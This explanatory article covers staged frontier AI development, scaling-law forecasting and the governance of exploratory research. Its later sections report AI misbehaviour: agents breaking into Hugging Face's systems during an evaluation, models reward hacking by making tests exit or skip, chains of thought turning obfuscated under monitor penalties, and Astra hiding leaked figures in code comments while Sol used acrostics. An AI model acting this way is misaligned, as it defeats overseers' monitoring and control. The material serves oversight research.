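# Staged development and release at frontier AI labs, and whether exploratory research can stay free of safety-critical commitments

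## Stages of model development and what counts as a commitment

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models in stages. Researchers run small experiments, the company pays for a large training run, its staff use the resulting model internally, and then outsiders get access. Most safety rules were developed around this release to outsiders, as they were for other products. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares this approach to crash-testing a car before selling it, where the main risk falls on the buyer.

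If AI models are like cars, work before release is exploratory, and researchers can change their minds and leave binding decisions for later. Whether AI development works this way depends on what happens at each stage and how reversible it is.

### From first experiment to public product

Work on a new model starts with models far too small to sell. Researchers train many of them, varying the mix of text, the layout of the network or the training settings. These experiments are exploratory research, done to find out what works before the company has decided to build a particular large model. Cheap runs help researchers predict how an expensive one will turn out.

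The large training run begins with pre-training. The model receives text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The usual measure of performance is the loss, the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

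Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and a grader, often a piece of software, scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In much of this work, the model acts as an agent, running commands and operating other software over many steps. A model in RL is therefore already taking actions, within the environment its developers provide.

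At intervals during training, the company saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a working model. Staff can test it or return to it if the run goes wrong, and a thief can steal it. Outsiders sometimes get access to checkpoints before release. According to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 external testers had access to snapshots of GPT-4o from different stages of training for several months before its launch.

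An evaluation, in the narrow sense, is a fixed set of tasks with defined criteria for judging the model's responses. Developers can run one before a model is finished. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks signs of misbehaviour from one RL step to the next and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. The post also explains that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. OpenAI found that models prone to reasoning about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases.

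The last two stages are internal deployment and release. In internal deployment, the company's own staff and systems use the model for practical work. Release opens it to outsiders, often in steps. OpenAI argues that a company should begin with limited, monitored deployment that it can still roll back, because test conditions never perfectly match real use.

The case of OpenAI's model Astra crosses these lines. On 7 August 2026, while still training and evaluating Astra, OpenAI concluded that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, in any setting, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still idle because staff had not yet moved them to more secure systems. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified Astra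 as its first model at the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without human guidance at each step. A finding with large consequences for release had therefore already changed the conditions under which OpenAI's own researchers could run the model.

### OpenAI's three stages

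OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides model development and release into three stages. In research, the company trains, tests and uses models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that restrict what a program can reach. In internal deployment, employees use models for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations more broadly get access. The stages do not distinguish small experiments from the largest training run, since both count as research.

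Four layers of protection run through the stages:

- model alignment, which means training the model to behave as its developers intend
- sandboxing
- blocking safeguards, which stop an action or an answer
- monitoring, which detects bad behaviour so that people can intervene

OpenAI calls this arrangement defence in depth. If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm.

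How much OpenAI relies on each layer of safeguards changes as a model moves through development. During research, nobody can yet be sure the model is aligned, so OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. It now holds that frontier training should run without live internet access. Sandboxes restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines separate the work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models continually try to break out.

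A model needs wider access when staff use it, since it cannot repair the company's code, for example, without access to that code. Employees can give it access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in its summary of the post, and OpenAI then relies more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring. The company puts more weight on alignment and system-level controls as access widens further. Safety then depends increasingly on the model's own dispositions, which is awkward because they are harder to inspect than a network barrier.

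Monitoring depends on what OpenAI calls monitorability, which is how reliably an overseer can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Current models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A model that writes in its chain of thought that it is about to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without writing down the plan.

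To move from one stage to the next, a model needs a safety review of whether its combined protections are sufficient for its capabilities and access. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. All of these people are part of OpenAI or its foundation. The November post makes the review compulsory, but adds only that the advisory group "may" look at the result.

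Gates exist within the research stage too. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reported that every OpenAI research job in which a model acts as an agent must now link to an approved safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the activity is acceptably safe in its setting. Researchers must therefore meet a safety requirement before an agent produces any output, even when they are testing a tentative idea.

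### A test for safety-critical commitments

Stage names alone do not show which decisions matter. A more direct way is to ask two things about any decision:

1. Can it cause serious harm before the next review?
2. Does it make a later safeguard impossible or much costlier?

If the answer to either is yes, the decision is a safety-critical commitment, even if whoever made it didn't intend it as one. This test was devised for this reference and has no official standing. It most closely resembles a criterion in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which gives priority to risks that are "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI uses that criterion to choose which dangerous capabilities to track, not to classify decisions.

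The choice of a learning rate is not a commitment in this sense, though a bad choice may cost a great deal of money. In its simplest form, each training step replaces the weights θ with θ − ηg, where g is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If η is too large, the loss jumps about or explodes, and if it is too small, the run wastes computing time. Either problem normally shows up in the loss, and staff can go back to a checkpoint and try another value. Nobody outside the lab is worse off, and every safeguard remains available.

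The decision to train a powerful model at all is another matter. METR pointed out that training is much less reversible than use or release. A company can withdraw a model from its customers and end the misuse that came through them, while stopping a training run does nothing about the risk that someone steals the weights. (It could delete the weights, though after a costly run it has every reason to keep them.)

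Staff can withdraw a test agent's internet access at any moment, so granting it rules out no later safeguard, but they may not act quickly enough to prevent harm. Under the procedure that OpenAI described in August, the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors surfacing something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. That allows for up to an hour, which is a long time for an agent that can attack other computers. OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Raj reported that a newer system, Control Room, stops a job's output within 35 seconds, but this doesn't include the time it takes a person or an automated system to decide to stop the job. How much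 these delays matter depends on the agent, since a weak model with a web browser is unlikely to do serious harm in an hour, but Astra could.

Another case is training against a model's visible reasoning, as when a grader reads the chain of thought and marks the model down whenever it finds a plan to cheat. The reward, which depended on the model's actions, R(a), now also depends on its reasoning text, R(a, c). The model can then score better either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. This may cause no immediate harm, but if training favours the second option, later monitors lose the evidence they rely on, and the remedy may be to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the training. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines therefore recommend that automated graders not see the model's reasoning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported.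 This precaution does not establish how large the effect is. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists a study of how training and architecture affect the usefulness of a chain of thought for oversight.

Applying the test requires judgement about what counts as "serious" or "much costlier", and the answer to its question about harm depends on how often the company runs reviews. A company that checks its agents every minute has fewer commitments of that kind than one that checks monthly. Frequent checks help less in the reasoning case, because the damage may already be in the weights by the time a reviewer notices it.

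In policy debates, "commitment" usually means a public promise. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, several companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a pledge to publish safety frameworks, as OpenAI announced at the time. Companies can deliver less than they promise. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements OpenAI signed with four outside assessors on 16 November give them some of the internal resources that researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot but judged that it fell short of the pledge. OpenAI can widen that access later without changing any model's weights. But a researcher who lets a grader read the chain of thought may have made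 a commitment that is hard to undo, even without promising anyone anything.

### Three possible answers

One view is that exploratory research can largely stay free of safety-critical commitments, and that light governance is enough. Most experiments resemble the choice of a learning rate. They involve small models and reversible settings, and reviewing each one would slow down all research, including safety work. OpenAI's conduct in August gives this view some support. While its largest planned RL run was on hold, OpenAI used smaller-scale training to study model behaviour and check its safeguards. OpenAI's framework also partly fits this view, since it requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model at the High capability level and extends that requirement to development only at the Critical level.

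Others hold that exploratory research cannot be free of safety-critical commitments. METR listed theft of the weights, misuse by employees and agents that pursue unintended goals, all of which can do harm before any release, and compared AI development with research on dangerous pathogens, where security has to come first. OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier RL run. The argument is strong for powerful models, but it gives much less reason to think that a small experiment with a weak model endangers anybody. METR itself asked for earlier testing and better forecasts, not for a review of every trial.

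The remaining answer is to tie rules to a model's capability and access, whatever the company calls the stage. The OpenAI framework already does this at its Critical level, where safeguards apply during development "irrespective of deployment plans". The August monitoring rule does too, since it covers all RL training and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed something similar for the whole industry, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Under their proposal, a company would have to prove that it has adequate safeguards each time its models are about to pass a set capability limit. The criteria for the first limit would centre on monitorability. That might catch the damage from training against visible reasoning,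 which a rule about dangerous abilities alone would miss.

The proposal is weakest on measurement. OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity and other evaluations. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom also reported that outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. A company finds out what a model can do largely by training and testing it, so the rule has to rely on a forecast for the run that takes a model past a limit.

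## Exploratory research before a large training run

*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) notes that a company can usually afford to train a very large model only once. Researchers therefore have to settle its design beforehand, by experimenting on small models. They vary the architecture (the layout of the network), the data mix and the training settings, and try out rewards for later reinforcement learning. These experiments give the company a recipe for the large run and a forecast of how well the resulting model will predict text.

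### From an idea to a recipe

To compare two data mixes, researchers train the same small model on each and measure the loss on held-out text, which is in neither mix. The mix that gives the lower loss at a small model size may give the higher loss at a large one, so researchers repeat the comparison at several sizes and look at how fast each loss falls as the model grows.

They can compare architectures in the same way. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary language models, which write from left to right, with diffusion models, which fill in hidden or corrupted words over several passes. For each of several compute budgets, the researchers trained models of different sizes and kept the lowest loss. They fitted a straight line to each architecture's losses on logarithmic axes and used the line for ordinary models as the reference. A rival architecture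 can differ from the reference by a constant factor at every budget, or its loss can fall at a different rate, which matters more to a company planning a run thousands of times larger.

Reward designs are harder to test on small models. In RL, a model learns from the difference between its better and worse attempts. A model that fails every attempt gets the same score each time, so it learns nothing. A researcher testing a new reward for difficult programming tasks therefore needs a fairly strong model from the start.

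*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the software to test it at scale, and look for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training. They then integrate the successful ideas into a core training run.

### Forecasting a large run from small ones

The forecast rests on a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of data it was trained on. A common form is:

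L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss.
- N is the number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts.
- D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.
- A and α describe the loss due to the model's limited size, and how quickly it shrinks as N grows.
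- B and β do the same for limited data.

Researchers choose N and D for each small run, measure L, and look for the values of E, A, α, B and β that fit the results best. The following example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose a team trains three models, each on 27 tokens per parameter:

| Parameters | Tokens | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 216 million | 5.7 |
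| 64 million | 1.7 billion | 3.7 |
| 512 million | 13.8 billion | 2.7 |

Each model is eight times as large as the previous one and is trained on eight times as much data. The loss falls by 2.0 and then by 1.0. If each further step halves the drop, the remaining drops are 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 1.0. The floor, E, is therefore 2.7 − 1.0 = 1.7. The three models' losses are 4, 2 and 1 above that floor, so multiplying size and data by eight halves the excess. If α and β are equal, then 8^α = 2 and α = 1/3.

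These runs can't separate A from B, because size and data grew together. The team needs further runs that change one and hold the other fixed. Suppose those give A = 400 and B = 1,200. The team can now forecast a model with 262 billion parameters and 7.1 trillion tokens, three more eightfold steps up. The cube roots of N and D are about 6,400 and 19,200, so:

L = 1.7 + 400/6,400 + 1,200/19,200 = 1.825

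That is a perplexity of about 6, against 15 for the best of the small models. Compute grows roughly with N × D, so the large run would take about 262,000 times as much compute as the largest small run. An extrapolation that long is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the third loss had been 2.72 instead of 2.70, the forecast would have been 1.89, which is more than 0.06 higher. This is a good reason to add runs at intermediate sizes before paying for the large one.

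The same formula shows how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. The loss is lowest when the same small percentage increase in either would bring the same gain, or αA/N^α = βB/D^β. In the example, 27 tokens per parameter meets this condition. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) derives that the excess loss of the best possible run with compute C is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With both exponents at 1/3, the power is −1/6, so halving the excess loss takes 64 times the compute.

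Hoffmann and colleagues made this form of the law standard in 2022 with the Chinchilla paper. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had fitted simpler power laws, and its results favoured spending most extra compute on a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues tested at larger scales and with better settings, according to *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024). They found that α and β were roughly equal, so model size and data should grow in proportion. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) points out that many models of the time were therefore too large for the amount of data they were trained on.

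No single formula has replaced the 2022 law. Companies now often train smaller models on much more data than would be optimal under that law, as Meta did with Llama, because smaller models are cheaper to run for millions of users. The supply of new text is also limited. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) addresses this limit, and later versions of the law give repeated text less weight because it quickly loses its value. Researchers have also fitted separate laws for other architectures. OpenAI and Anthropic published loss curves in late 2026, but outsiders cannot use them to work out the constants that the leading companies use today, because the curves plot loss against time and omit the parameters and tokens behind each point.

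### Why a loss forecast misses dangerous abilities

Loss is an average over a great many tokens. A model's skill at finding security flaws may affect only a tiny share of them, so it can improve a lot while the average hardly changes.

OpenAI's loss figures gave it little advance knowledge of what its models would be able to do. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the figures, which *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes as covering 13 models tested on held-out data from OpenAI's codebase. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make productive use of a chain of thought. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company had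 been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when an upgrade to a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have easily foreseen which ability would appear at which loss. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

RL widens the gap, since it comes after the stage that the loss measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training, but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. He compared loss with Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of general ability. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, the figures for four OpenAI models were:

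| Model | Pre-training loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their ability scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores below both o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss, though their scores rose from 130 to 140.

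Researchers can also forecast test results directly. The 2025 work on generative evaluations fits scaling laws to results on tests where a model has to produce an answer, rather than to the model's loss. This helps with abilities that someone has thought to test and that small models show at least faintly. If every small model scores zero, there is no trend to extend, and this is probably true of many dangerous abilities. A company that approves a large run based on its loss forecast therefore can't know whether it is about to build something like Astra, whose possible critical cyber capabilities OpenAI recognised only while training and testing the model.

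### How much compute goes to experiments

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It put OpenAI's research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024. Press reports of documents shown to investors put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion a year, with OpenAI spreading the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. It estimated that the final training runs for models OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o3, cost about a tenth of the $5 billion total.

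Both parts of that fraction are uncertain. The investor documents relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had to estimate the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price ($1.50 to $3). The cost using all three high estimates is about nine times the cost using all three low ones. OpenAI has not disclosed how it distinguishes training compute from research compute.

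Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was unusual, using disclosures from two Chinese developers. MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their research and development compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs of released models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
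| MiniMax (late 2024 to autumn 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders, though they consider three companies too few to tell. The finding that final runs account for less than half of the spending is better supported, since it holds for all three.

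The 90% of OpenAI's research compute spending that went to work other than final training runs covers more than small experiments. It also includes synthetic data (text that models generate for training), basic research, and models that the company trained but never released, which may be as large as the released ones. The figures measure money, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the actual computation is probably lower. An experiment that is small for OpenAI could also be large for another company. MiniMax's research compute bill for a year, including final runs, was about 3% of what OpenAI spent on everything other than final runs.

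The newer figures are totals. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* gives a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2025. If the final runs' share had stayed at a tenth, about $8 billion would have gone to everything else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's total compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion. Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, but Denain and Wu hope that share listings by OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX will bring better data.

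The split matters for governance because people who discuss compute thresholds are usually thinking of the final run, while most of the spending at all three companies goes to other work.

### Who approves an experiment

OpenAI wrote in its September account of its research that people still "judge which ideas and results to pursue" and decide whether to scale them up. It did not say who those people are, what criteria they use or what sign-off, if any, an ordinary experiment needs. Its published rules depend mostly on what a model can do and what it has access to.

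Before August 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. The August rule extended monitoring to all such runs, but only for models at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI also requires stronger isolation for any job that executes code written by a model. Neither rule applies when a researcher trains a small model on two data mixes and compares the losses. This work also involves no agent, so it needs no approved safety case.

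OpenAI's broader policies mention this phase only loosely. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development", which permits an early assessment without requiring one. The framework's systemic risk modelling informs evaluations before deployment. The *Preparedness Framework* applies during development once a model is at the Critical level, and the company's guidelines on safety cases concern frontier RL runs. None of these policies requires a risk assessment for a small pre-training experiment, and that is defensible on the evidence so far.

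### The case for light governance

A model with a few hundred million parameters, trained only to predict text, cannot break into a computer network, and its weights are of little use to a thief. Researchers also drop most of the ideas they try, so someone who had to review every idea would spend most of their time on ones that would soon be dropped anyway.

Such a review would also be uninformative, because a small experiment usually produces a loss figure, and a reviewer can't tell from this whether a model thousands of times larger will be dangerous. The number of experiments makes the delay worse. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. Monitoring also takes compute, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the inference compute that it monitors. That may be reasonable for a model like Astra, but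 monitoring a model that can't do any harm achieves very little.

Safety research needs this freedom as much as any other research. To find out whether a training method makes models dishonest, researchers have to train models with and without it, and they should expect some of those models to turn out badly. When OpenAI restricted its research systems after the Hugging Face attack, it also limited safety work, and had to put safety and alignment jobs first in the queue for the new, more secure environments. Most of the computing capacity it gave to Astra-class RL experiments between 20 July and 6 August went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements.

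These restrictions also show that a company can tighten the rules for a strong model without stopping research on weaker ones. In the week after OpenAI imposed extra controls on Astra on 7 August, computing capacity for Astra-class RL work fell by a further 59.2%, while capacity for other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI calculated that the increase offset about 85% of the fall. This is discouraging for anyone who hoped the controls would slow AI research overall, but it is fairly good evidence for light governance of weak models, since researchers evidently had plenty of useful work to do on them.

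### What the case depends on

All of this assumes that the experiments use weak models, and many no longer do. The Astra-class runs in July and August were experiments, and they used a model from the strongest class OpenAI had. Work on rewards, monitoring or agent behaviour often has to start from such a model because weaker ones can't do the tasks. An experiment of this kind may take an hour and cost little, but the model still has all the abilities it gained in the earlier large training run.

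AI agents may also help run the experiment. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and agents were increasingly monitoring training runs. An experiment on a small, harmless model can therefore involve a much stronger model that writes the code, starts the job and reads the results. A rule that applies only to the model in training would not cover the stronger model, which is the one that can act.

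Somebody also has to review the ideas that succeed. Light review of discarded ideas doesn't reduce safety, but a successful idea goes into the training recipe, and its side effects may go with it. Researchers who chose it because it lowered the loss may know nothing about how it affects people's ability to monitor the finished model. The easiest time to check is after an idea has won its comparisons but before it enters the large run, when few ideas are left to review and dropping one is still easy.

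The definition of a weak model also has to keep up with the research. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI credits long-term research and investment in compute for most of the change. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and doubts it, but concedes that OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out data. If the acceleration is real, a company that wrote its exemption around the models of 2025 would soon be exempting much stronger ones.

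Compute is a poor measure of ability here. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and many took far less. Exempting every run below a fixed amount of compute could therefore exempt a very capable model. It would be safer to base the exemption on the tested abilities of the model an experiment starts from, and of any agent that helps to run it. If the model is trained from scratch, the company has to rely on a forecast until there is a checkpoint to test.

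## Early technical choices that limit later safeguards

A harmless experiment on a small model can still affect how well people can control a large one if the company applies the result when training the large model.

David Collingridge described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they can't tell what effects it will have. By the time they can, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. AI companies face this dilemma while developing a single model. They can cheaply change the architecture of a small test model, but that model may be too weak to show whether the new architecture would help a stronger one hide its plans.

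How much this matters depends on what it costs to go back, and that varies a great deal from one choice to another.

### Rewarding or penalising the chain of thought

A chain of thought can reveal a lot to monitors because ordinary RL scores only the model's answer or actions. The reasoning text can therefore contain anything that helps the model score well, including an open plan to cheat.

Suppose a company adds a penalty for such plans. The reward becomes R = s(a) − λm(c), where s is the score for the actions, m is 1 if a monitor finds a plan to cheat in the reasoning and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the penalty. To take invented numbers, say that an honest attempt passes the tests one time in five, that cheating always passes, and that λ is 0.9:

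| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.2 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 0.1 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1.0 |

The penalty seems to work against open cheating, which now gets less reward than honest work. But silent cheating gets the most reward, and raising λ doesn't reduce it because the monitor never detects the cheating. Training will reinforce silent cheating if the model happens to try it often enough.

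Baker and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment at OpenAI and reported it in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a model to write code and rewarded it when the code passed a set of tests. The model found that it could pass without solving the problem, either by making the program exit before the tests ran or by making the testing software skip them. A weaker model, GPT-4o, monitored it and caught 95% of these cheats when it read the chain of thought, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions.

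The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained again. A little of this training reduced the cheating somewhat. With more of it, the model still cheated often, but its chain of thought no longer mentioned the plan and the monitor missed it. The experiment covered one family of models and a narrow kind of cheating, so it doesn't establish how much of this training is too much. It does show that this can happen, and OpenAI now advises against letting graders see the reasoning.

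Keeping the text away from graders removes only the most direct pressure. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper whose co-authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called the opportunity to read a model's reasoning fragile and listed several other ways to lose it:

- The same weights write the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can also make the reasoning look good.
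- People who rate answers may see the reasoning too. Their ratings train a reward model, which predicts what people will like, and that reward model then trains later models without ever reading a chain of thought.
- Engineers use monitors to find loopholes in training tasks and close them. They close the ones that models write about, and the loopholes that remain are those a model can exploit silently.
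- As companies do more RL, less of the training comes from human text, and the reasoning may drift away from ordinary English.

The paper also distinguishes two reasons why models write down their reasoning. They need the text as working memory on hard tasks, but only tend to write it on easier ones. Training can remove the tendency more easily than the need, so monitoring is probably most reliable for long, difficult plans and least reliable for harmful acts that take little thought.

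OpenAI's results for Astra are fairly consistent with this. In the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, then answers a question about what the first model did, such as whether a planted hint changed its answer. The score depends on the share of real cases that the monitor catches and the share of innocent cases that it clears. If the score is the product of the two shares, a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

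Astra scored lower than its predecessor Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the drop came from shorter chains of thought, which were more often empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, but it persisted in two groups of tests where planted information shifted Astra's answers and the reasoning offered what looked like an independent justification. Astra did better than Sol when the monitor saw only the models' actions, though not always for a good reason. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it usually hid them in conspicuous code comments, while Sol used acrostics and image captions.

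Another set of tests measured how well a model can control its reasoning text when a user asks it to, for instance by writing only in lower case. A model that can do this might also keep an incriminating plan out of the text. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When a user told Astra to think about anything except the question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and still answered correctly.

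OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could conceal the reasoning a hard task requires inside innocent-looking text. When OpenAI tested sabotage in a copy of its systems, a sensitive monitor that saw both actions and reasoning caught nearly every attempt, although the monitoring OpenAI uses in practice sometimes failed to treat the sabotage as urgent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that most of the evasion results come from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

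A penalty for long reasoning could have shortened Astra's reasoning chains, as could greater ability, because a stronger model needs fewer written steps. The results don't show that anyone trained Astra to hide its reasoning. They are better evidence that monitorability can fall without anyone choosing to reduce it than that one particular decision caused the drop.

A company can fairly easily reverse a loss of monitorability if it arose during RL and the company notices it. Korbak and colleagues suggest returning to an earlier checkpoint, so that the company repeats only the training done since then. The company must have kept earlier checkpoints and tested monitorability often enough to know which one to use. OpenAI has said that it will not accept a further fall in monitorability beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to demonstrate that a model's alignment carries over to new situations.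 It promised to explain its approach in the following months.

### Architectures that reason without readable text

Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers and use the top layer's output to determine the next token. Information can travel from a high layer back to a lower one only through a token that the model outputs and then takes back in as input at the bottom. A model with 64 layers can therefore do at most 64 consecutive layers of processing before it has to output a token. A long plan has to pass through the text many times, and by default people can read that text.

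Latent reasoning takes place in a model's activations rather than in text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes several designs that increase it. Some send the activations through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes a token. Others compress earlier tokens into a set of numbers that the model carries forward. Text diffusion models are another type. Researchers have a reason to avoid putting every step into text, because each token can hold only a small part of what is in the activations. According to *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026), these designs all lose a reasoning trace that people can read directly.

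In September 2026 The Information reported that part of OpenAI's Astra model was a looped Transformer, which runs some of its layers several times for each token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, wrote that looped models in published studies matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which appeals to a company whose customers complain about cost. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

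A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it does more processing between tokens. If p layers run once and b layers run r times, the depth between tokens is p + b × r. A 32-layer model that runs every layer twice has the same depth as a 64-layer model that runs each layer once. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post on a discussion forum for AI researchers, sees no inherent reason why the looped version should be harder to monitor. Pachocki said in response to the report that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker for reasons that did not depend on the architecture.

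A factor of two may still matter. The post cites experiments that measured the longest task, in human working time, that a model could do without writing any reasoning. Multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 doubled that length. If that rate holds, twice as many layers would make the longest task about six times as long (1.3^2.6 ≈ 2, and 2^2.6 ≈ 6). The real effect of looping is probably smaller, because running the same layers again is likely to help less than adding new ones. Flaws in the experiments also make the 1.3 figure uncertain. More reassuringly, the post estimates that doubling a model's ability to evade monitors in SHADE-Arena, a test of hidden sabotage, would take six to eight times as many layers.

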